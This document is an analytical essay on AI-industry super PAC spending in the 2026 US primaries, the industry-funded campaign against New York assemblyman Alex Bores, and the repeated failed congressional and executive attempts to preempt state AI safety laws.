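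According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries by 9 July 2026. Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost in Illinois, and the other two had not yet faced voters. The table lists some of the main races, with spending figures from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, the Los Angeles Times and Citation Needed.

| Race | Candidate | Network's support | Other factors | Primary |
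|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | $500,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Texas 10th | Chris Gober (R) | $750,000 | Past work for Elon Musk and Ted Cruz | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $500,000 | Had run for the seat in 2024 | Won |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | $1.1 million | Former member of Congress; help from crypto and pro-Israel groups | Won |
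| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | $1.4 million | Former member of Congress; past fraud case; $1 million of opposing spending from Public First's network | Lost |
| Georgia 1st | Jim Kingston (R) | $960,000 | No Trump endorsement by April | Won |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | $877,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won |

As with the crypto industry's endorsements, a high win rate may show only that the group picked likely winners. If the network's money had no effect and each of the 26 candidates whose primaries were over had started with a 95 percent chance of winning, at least 25 would have won about 62 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance each, that would have happened about 25 percent of the time, and with a 60 percent chance each, only about three times in 100,000. The win rate is therefore strong evidence of influence only if most of the races were competitive at the start.

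Many of the candidates Leading the Future supported probably didn't need its help to win. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma as frontrunners for Senate nominations when the network announced its support. Both had Trump's endorsement, as did Kurt Alme, the network's choice for the Senate in Montana. A Trump endorsement is a large advantage in a Republican primary, and the network's win rate doesn't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the advertisements.

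Flint's race shows how hard it is to tell how much the spending mattered. His opponent Al Olszewski, who lost by 30 points, told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that kind of money. The $877,000 of advertising may have widened the margin, but earlier research gives little reason to think it could move a race by 30 points, and Flint also had the president's support.

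The races in Illinois and North Carolina are a little more informative. Bean and Buckhout each beat several rivals without an endorsement from Trump, so outside money could have mattered more. But Bean also had help from other industries, and Buckhout was already known from her earlier campaign. Jackson lost a race in which Public First's network spent almost as much against him as Leading the Future spent for him. A fair test of the spending's effect would compare the candidates Leading the Future supported with similar ones it ignored, using polls taken before it announced its support.

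Backing favourites could still serve the network's purpose, because a new member of Congress may be grateful even for help she didn't need and may return calls from the donors' lobbyists. But the network's judgement of safe seats was imperfect. Buckhout and Flint both lost in November, although Axios had written in March that Buckhout's nomination all but guaranteed her a place in Congress, and Fox News had called Flint's district reliably Republican.

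### One opponent among fifty candidates

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, which was 22 percent of its reported campaign spending and nearly 14 times the average of about $600,000 it spent on each candidate it supported. It reported no spending against any Republican or any sitting member of Congress, although it supported Buckhout, who was challenging a sitting member.

Supporters of stricter rules could find this reassuring. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races by July, and Leading the Future had spent against only one of them. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, benefited from $1.6 million in Public First spending, with no reported attack from Leading the Future. Based on these records, a member of Congress would estimate her own risk of being attacked as close to zero.

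Leading the Future probably didn't hold back because most officials had already given way, though the theory of threats allows for that. Few candidates would then have been left for it to punish, and Public First found plenty to support. Lack of money doesn't explain the restraint either, because the network still had $34 million in cash in Sledge's late-October analysis, enough for four more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Leading the Future may have preferred to win allies, thought that one expensive attack was enough of a warning, or found that the first attack caused too much trouble to repeat.

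The overall count understates the risk to state legislators. Bores promoted a state AI law and then ran for an open seat in a crowded primary, without the name recognition and fundraising advantages of a member of Congress. The experience of established incumbents is a poor guide to the risk for a state legislator with the same record and ambitions.

### Other groups on the industry's side

Leading the Future reportedly displeased the White House by helping Democrats as well as Republicans, so Trump's allies created a separate group. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the group, Innovation Council Action, in March 2026 with a claimed budget of $100 million. He promised to support policymakers who stood with the president and to "hold accountable the ones who don't", according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million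 campaign*. This warning is more explicit than anything in Moffatt's and Vlasto's published statements.

Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending by the group in federal or state records. A PAC with the same website address had closed in April. The group's spokesperson said the PAC had never been part of its plans and that earlier reports of its budget remained accurate. As a nonprofit, the group can keep its donors secret, so outsiders can't check whether it ever had $100 million. Officials who took the announcement seriously may have felt some pressure in the meantime, at almost no cost to the group.

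Meta has its own super PACs, which concentrate on state elections. By the summer, Leading the Future was the only pro-industry AI network with a substantial record of spending on federal campaigns. It had attacked one candidate, and that attack is the closest thing to a direct test of its threat.

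## Did industry money defeat Alex Bores?

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026, finishing four points behind Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI safety rules had spent more than twice as much to help him. In a race that close, a modest effect from either side's advertising could have decided it, and observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the result.

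### The network's first target

Bores worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before he was elected in 2022 to represent part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. He became the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In September 2025 Jerry Nadler announced that he would retire after more than 30 years in Congress, and Bores joined a crowded race to succeed him. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic.

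Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act. The network's leaders said his legislation would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a copy of CNBC's report. Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that he heard about the plan the day before and that the network first promised to spend "millions". Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million. It eventually spent $8.3 million.

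The advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with military and immigration enforcement contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. They also criticised the support he received from rival super PACs, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs Leading the Future. The network evidently picked a subject that would bother Democratic voters in Manhattan, much as Fairshake had attacked Katie Porter over corporate donations.

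Bores made the attack central to his campaign. He turned the announcement into a fundraising appeal, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. He also told voters that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was working with Bores, because it had made him better known in the district than ever.

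Bores also asked other politicians to treat his race as a test of the industry's power. If the advertisements beat him, he wrote, "a chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. If he won, others would see that a candidate could withstand the spending. This was a good way to attract money and attention, but it also helped Leading the Future when he lost.

### The money and the votes

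Most of the outside money for Bores came from Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC in the Public First network. The day after the primary, Transformer put the super PAC's spending at more than $13 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* puts it at about $15 million, citing CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October. Sledge's count of $21.3 million from the two networks together fits the lower figure.

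Two smaller groups also supported him. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC, backed by AI workers and people connected to the AI safety movement, spent $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

The usual total for the race, $27 million, covers only these groups and Leading the Future. It leaves out at least $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support Lasher, which is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. By early June, Lasher's own campaign had raised $2.6 million and Bores's had raised $3.7 million. Altogether, Lasher stood to benefit from about $21 million, including the money spent against Bores, and Bores from between $22 million and $25 million.

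Lasher received 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) and Bores 37,637 (34.9 percent). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 percent. Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, took 7 percent and George Conway, a former Republican who ran on impeaching Trump, took 6 percent. Conway's campaign had raised $6.6 million by early June, more than any other candidate's. The super PACs supporting Bores spent about $500 for each vote he received.

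### What the polls showed

Published polls of the race seem to begin in February 2026, nearly three months after Leading the Future's announcement, and people with a stake in the outcome paid for some of them. Conway's campaign commissioned the poll described in polling firm GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), City & State (2026) reported. Dream NYC, which supported Bores, released a poll from the same week, according to Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*. Bores had 11 percent in Conway's poll and 20 percent in Dream NYC's, a gap more than twice the final margin.

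Four later surveys give some idea of how the race developed. Hart Research Associates finished interviewing for its *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) in March, and Honan Strategy Group polled the district in April. Emerson College Polling surveyed it in mid-May, and AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, published a poll of voters aged 50 and over in June.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
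|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February, Dream NYC (supported Bores) | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 25 February to 2 March, GQR (for Conway) | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| March, Hart Research Associates | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| April, Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| May, Emerson College Polling | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| June, AARP (voters aged 50 and over) | 21% | 32% | 9% | 21% |
| Result, 23 June | 35% | 39% | 11% | |

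Apart from Conway's poll, Bores stayed close to 20 percent from late February to mid-May. Other polls in May had him slightly ahead of Lasher, and Transformer notes that all of that month's polls put the gap at four points or less. Between Emerson's survey and the election, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. Those gains add up to the 32 percent who had been undecided, so late deciders probably split almost evenly. The polls can't show much more than this, because Emerson's margin of error was 4.8 points on each candidate's share, larger than the gap that decided the race.

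### Three explanations for the defeat

People who think the money beat Bores can point to Lasher's margin of 4,303 votes out of about 108,000. If the advertisements persuaded at least 2,152 people to switch from Bores to Lasher, they decided the race. The race was also a primary, where advertising tends to have more effect.

Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and much of their money arrived near the end of the campaign, when advertising should have the most effect. If industry money defeated him, $8 million of attacks must have moved more votes than about $19 million of support. That is possible if the support itself put voters off. Lasher and Schlossberg both argued that Bores would be in debt to the crypto industry, and Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his outside backing. In that case, Leading the Future hurt Bores partly by provoking his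 supporters' spending.

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, gave Axios nearly the opposite explanation. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Transformer also credits the attack with generating sympathetic national coverage and helping to bring in the safety groups' money.

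Calvin's starting point is hard to check without a public poll from before November. The closest poll, taken by the firm Schoen Cooperman in early February, had Bores at 9 percent and Lasher at 8 percent. Lasher then rose more than Bores did, without an attack from the AI industry to make him better known. Many voters hadn't heard of either man in February and had to choose by June, so both would probably have gained support anyway.

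Betting on the prediction market Kalshi offers some support for Calvin. According to Transformer, traders gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning when the network entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. Lasher's chance rose from 61 to 68 percent over the same period. Traders came to see Bores as Lasher's main rival, which fits the idea that the attack raised his profile, but they never thought he was likely to win.

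Hart's March survey also suggests that becoming better known may have helped Bores. Among voters who knew all four leading candidates, he led Lasher by 38 percent to 24, compared with 19 to 14 among all voters. But people who could already identify four candidates in March follow politics closely, and they may have liked a specialist in AI law more than other voters would have, even after hearing about him.

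Local politics alone could explain Bores's loss. Lasher once worked for Nadler and later served as Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. So did the city's comptroller and the Manhattan borough president, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. West Side voters, Lasher's base, had already helped Nadler defeat the East Side's congresswoman, Carolyn Maloney, when their districts merged in 2022. Lasher won the West Side comfortably and also took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Maloney endorsed Bores and several large unions backed him, but he did best in the younger parts of the district.

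The two men differed little on policy. Bores couldn't name a difference when a *New Yorker* reporter asked him, which left voters to choose on personality, neighbourhood and endorsements. An endorsement from Mayor Zohran Mamdani might have changed that choice, but he made none in the 12th district. His candidates won all three House primaries in which he took sides that day, according to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026).

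The endorsements explanation also has a weak point, because Lasher's support did not rise in the polls soon after Nadler endorsed him on 9 February. Schoen Cooperman had him at 8 percent just before the endorsement and 6 percent two weeks after. Voters may have taken longer to hear of it, or it may have mattered only once Bloomberg's money advertised it. Bloomberg's $10 million is also an example of heavy outside spending unrelated to AI, which can help a candidate too.

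These explanations partly answer different questions. If Leading the Future had stayed out and the safety groups had still spent $19 million, Bores might well have won, so in that sense the attack may have beaten him. But the safety groups would probably have spent less without the attack. If neither side had spent anything, Bores would have been a little-known assemblyman running against Nadler's chosen successor, and would probably have lost by more.

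For an official considering whether to sponsor an AI safety bill, the relevant question is whether Bores would have won if he had never written one. He would have avoided the attack, but he would also have lost the $19 million, the national attention and his main campaign theme. Nothing in the polls or the betting odds suggests that he would have beaten Lasher without them, so the RAISE Act probably didn't cost him the seat.

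### Why the result is a weak warning on policy

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. Transformer reports that he also promised to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance and to support wage insurance, which would replace part of the income that workers lose when they have to take lower-paid jobs. After winning, he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Leading the Future's $8.3 million is unlikely to have changed how the 12th district's member votes on most AI bills.

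The attack may have mattered more for which bills reach a vote. Bores promised to write federal rules with independent safety tests for the most capable models, and he had technical training and had already passed a state law. Lasher may vote for such a bill but might not spend a year writing one. Bores argued that the industry feared a legislator who understood its business and had already beaten it. If so, Leading the Future benefited from its spending, since a safety bill needs a committed sponsor before anyone can vote on it.

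*Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, from NOTUS, called the result a disappointment for Public First. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, agreed that its supporters had wanted to show they could elect a champion of AI regulation. He also doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. A legislator could reasonably conclude that leading on AI safety won't decide a primary by itself.

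### Why it may still warn on personal cost

Leading the Future left Lasher, a co-sponsor of the law, alone, while Bores, the lead sponsor, faced months of advertisements about his old employer. The comparison isn't exact, because Bores also made AI the centre of his congressional campaign and Lasher didn't. But it suggests to other state legislators that co-sponsoring a safety bill is fairly safe and that leading the effort is riskier. Kovacevich similarly described the network's message as a warning that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

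Bores also had help that few others could expect. Public First spent about $15 million on him out of a 2026 total of just over $63 million, which was enough to support only about four candidates at that level. An assemblywoman in a smaller state who sponsors a similar bill can't count on that much support. Even with it, Bores had to spend part of his campaign defending the people who were helping him. An official can decide that supporting AI safety rules isn't worth going through this without believing that the advertisements caused Bores's defeat.

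Before the vote, Bores claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. If true, this is the kind of quiet retreat that the theory of threats predicts. But the claim rests on the word of Bores, who gained from it, and party leaders who had seen surveys like Blue Rose's could have given the same advice without any threat.

Reporters found few other officials willing to say what they had learned from the race. Axios's main example is Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, who won his race for the state Senate on the same day that Bores lost. Fiefia had criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and promised to keep working on AI in his new post: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." Most of the pressure on him had come from the White House, which wanted him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had decided what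 to do before anyone knew the result in New York. His case is evidence that some sponsors persist under pressure, but it doesn't show what influenced officials who decided not to sponsor anything, and they have little reason to talk to reporters.

Leading the Future didn't boast either. When asked about the result, Josh Vlasto repeated the network's support for a national framework and didn't mention beating Bores. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible. But it may equally have wanted to avoid more bad publicity, with its donors under pressure over the race, or a quarrel with Lasher before he reached Congress. By November it was less restrained, and its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Bloomberg that any "failed candidate" who was serious about regulation should focus on building a broad coalition.

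## Why did the federal moratorium on state AI laws fail?

The AI industry lost its biggest fight in Congress on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The super PAC network Leading the Future launched the following month, so no AI super PAC was threatening senators when they voted. The vote therefore tests what lobbying and the president's support could achieve without that threat. Supporters of preempting state laws have kept trying since the network launched, but by early December 2026 they had not passed a statute.

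### How the moratorium reached the Senate floor

House Republicans put the moratorium nearly 300 pages into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts. It would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, objected that the ban came with no plan to address AI's risks.

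Putting the moratorium in a budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to proceed. But under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does not affect either by itself. To meet this rule, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, attached the ban to grants. The bill offered $500 million for AI and broadband infrastructure, and a state that wanted a share had to stop regulating AI. On 27 June, the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, decided that a narrower version of the moratorium could stay, according to News From The States.

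Tying the moratorium to grants made it eligible for a budget bill but also gave states a financial reason to fight it. Opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme (BEAD), not just the new $500 million, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. On Sunday 29 June they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices without permission.

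Critics thought the exemptions were nearly worthless. They argued that the exemptions would not protect any state AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to WCCB Charlotte's copy of the Associated Press report, *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The consumer group Public Citizen told senators that the new text "fixes nothing" in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes objections from a road safety group defending state rules for self-driving vehicles.

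Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the text was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz withdrew the compromise and urged his colleagues to take the provision out. Senators voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during an overnight session of amendments, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

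### Why the margin overstates the opposition

Cruz was one of the 99 senators who voted to remove his own provision. The deal on a five-year compromise had already collapsed, so senators who had been ready to accept it lost nothing by joining the majority. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side hadn't backed out, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Senate never voted on the compromise.

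The arithmetic suggests a much closer contest. Republicans held 53 seats, and if every senator voted, opponents needed 51 votes to strike the moratorium. All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to strike it, and two Republicans, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, sponsored the amendment, so opponents needed only two more votes. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, Cruz could have lost Collins and two other Republicans and still saved the moratorium on a tie. The outcome depended on a few Republicans, and Blackburn's change of mind could have moved several of them.

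Republican leaders also had a strong reason to drop the moratorium. The budget bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 with the Vice President's vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), so losing one more senator over a provision that had little to do with taxes would have defeated it.

The House had already passed the package with the ten-year ban in it. That vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the ban, since most Republicans who voted for the package were voting for tax cuts. Some members of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, later spoke out against the ban.

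The opposition was still substantial. Cruz had to halve the length of the moratorium and exempt popular laws to get a deal, which lasted about a day. But far fewer than 99 senators opposed all preemption of state AI laws.

### Who lobbied, and why the industry lost

The Trump administration supported the moratorium, as did what Axios called "some of the wealthiest companies in the world". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by Meta, and the Consumer Technology Association also supported it, making the usual arguments about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China. Federal lobbying filings don't show how much companies spent lobbying for the moratorium.

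The moratorium's opponents included 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. More than 260 state legislators also objected, as did conservative commentators, religious organisations, unions and over 100 groups concerned with consumers and children. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed to senators. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican officials who had opposed the moratorium.

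These opponents had far less money than the technology companies, but many of them mattered more to Republican senators. A governor is elected by the same voters as her state's senators, and a Republican governor can defend a state law without sounding like a Democrat. Governor Sanders called the result a win for the president's bill. Senators could vote against something Trump wanted and still present themselves as loyal to him.

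The industry had also asked for too much. A ban on nearly all state AI regulation threatened laws on deepfakes, robocalls, self-driving cars and the use of singers' voices, so it united groups with little else in common against it. AI safety rules were a minor part of the argument. Blackburn's examples of laws worth saving were protections for musicians and children, and a North Dakota law against using robots and drones to stalk people. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many senators would have defended a law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans.

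Congress also had nothing to replace the state laws. Blackburn said states should keep their powers until Congress passed its own protections, naming the Kids Online Safety Act, an online privacy law and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI copies of people's voices and appearance. She would accept preemption in return for them.

The industry usually benefits from how hard it is to pass a law, but this time it wanted one passed. Its lobbyists needed approval from the House, the Senate parliamentarian, Blackburn and then a Senate majority, and the effort failed when they lost Blackburn's support.

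### Did the defeat create Leading the Future?

Leading the Future launched the month after the vote with $100 million in initial backing. The timing suggests that the industry's largest donors had decided lobbying was not enough, but there is little direct evidence for this. Semafor's *Debatable*, a December 2025 account of the fight over state laws, mentions the launch without linking it to the July vote.

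The donors had other reasons to act that summer. Fairshake's record in 2024 had given them a model, and the Senate had just passed the crypto industry's stablecoin bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in both industries, could see that crypto had won with a super PAC while AI had lost without one. The moratorium was harder to pass, though, because it would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones, as the stablecoin bill did. A group that hoped to influence the 2026 primaries also needed to start raising money in 2025, regardless of the Senate vote. The defeat probably helped persuade the donors, but they might well have formed the network without it.

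### The defence bill, with the network in place

On 17 November 2025, the day Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill (NDAA). Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this bill, which they need to pass every year (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump posted his support the next day: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

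Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a poison pill. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said the companies were spending even more on lobbying and that the new attempt showed how high a priority the ban was for them. He also noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate leader John Thune, both Republicans, had done little to promote it. Semafor reported that by early December the ban had failed and the bill no longer included a separate measure to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

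Some Republicans opposed a moratorium in principle. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, a member of the Commerce Committee, told Semafor that it would be a mistake and that federal law should set minimum standards that states could exceed. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, argued for the industry's position that there should be a single standard, and counted about 1,200 state proposals and laws.

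This was the first attempt at preemption that Leading the Future could have influenced, and it also failed. It is only a weak test of whether the network's threat works, because the network was three months old and had spent little. It had just named its first target, the sponsor of a state law, so members of Congress who opposed preemption had little reason to expect that it would target them.

### What the White House tried without Congress

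On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were told to consider withholding grants, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promised that the administration would leave state child safety laws alone. The same promise might have weakened opposition to the moratorium in July if senators had trusted it.

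An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that favours stronger privacy protection, as saying that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

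The threat of lawsuits may have done more to change state AI laws than any court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators may have wanted changes anyway, but the prospect of an expensive lawsuit gives a state a reason to back down that is unrelated to campaign money.

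In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law. A later administration could withdraw such a statement or revoke the order, so companies can't rely on either for long.

On 20 March 2026 the White House also published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The technology trade group CCIA welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The same month Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. It includes the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, the same protections she was seeking when she abandoned Cruz eight months earlier.

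### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

Policy analysts at a Washington event said technology companies were increasingly lobbying Congress for a national standard by May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the audience that preemption would become harder the longer Congress waited, because states would have more laws to lose.

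On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Developers that broke the rules could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

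The draft offered much more than the 2025 moratorium but met a similar reaction. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which critics thought was hard to distinguish from abolishing them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

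On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They worried about the boundary between building a model and using it. If a state requires a chatbot to refuse certain requests from children, a company could argue that the rule dictates how it trains the chatbot, and a judge would have to decide. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had helped to stop.

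Trahan had already faced significant criticism for considering a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Her critics thought she was conceding too much to the industry. Supporting preemption can hurt an official politically, as can supporting safety rules, and industry money can't easily protect her from critics in her own party.

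The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills because up to eight House committees would have had to consider a single bill. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties under the bill that increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending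 would need an independent organisation to assess them continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and covers only the subjects on which the bill sets federal duties. States would keep their laws protecting children and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI. But the summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill would displace mainly state safety laws and replace them with federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have blocked safety laws along with other state AI laws.

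In late July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, but CCIA was not among them. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

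| Attempt | What states would lose | What the public would get in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | Nearly all AI regulation, for ten years | No federal rules | Senate removed it 99 to 1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Most AI regulation, for five years | Exemptions for some popular laws | Collapsed within about a day |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws | No details released at the time | Left out of the bill |
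| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and any laws the government beats in court | No federal rules | Still in force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Divided into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New safety duties for developers | Similar duties, plus power to suspend dangerous models | In committee |
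| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker safety laws | The same, with added duties | Full text unpublished |

Each bill since the defence bill attempt would have taken less from states and put more duties on companies, while the industry's political spending grew. If that spending had been making members of Congress more compliant, the terms should have moved in the industry's favour, though they might have moved further against it without the spending. A simpler explanation is that a preemption bill needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats wanted safety rules in exchange and could ask for more after November.

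### Why Congress has passed neither

Congress has not passed an AI safety law either. Senators from both parties spent part of 2026 trying to write one, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the group could even introduce a bill before the election.

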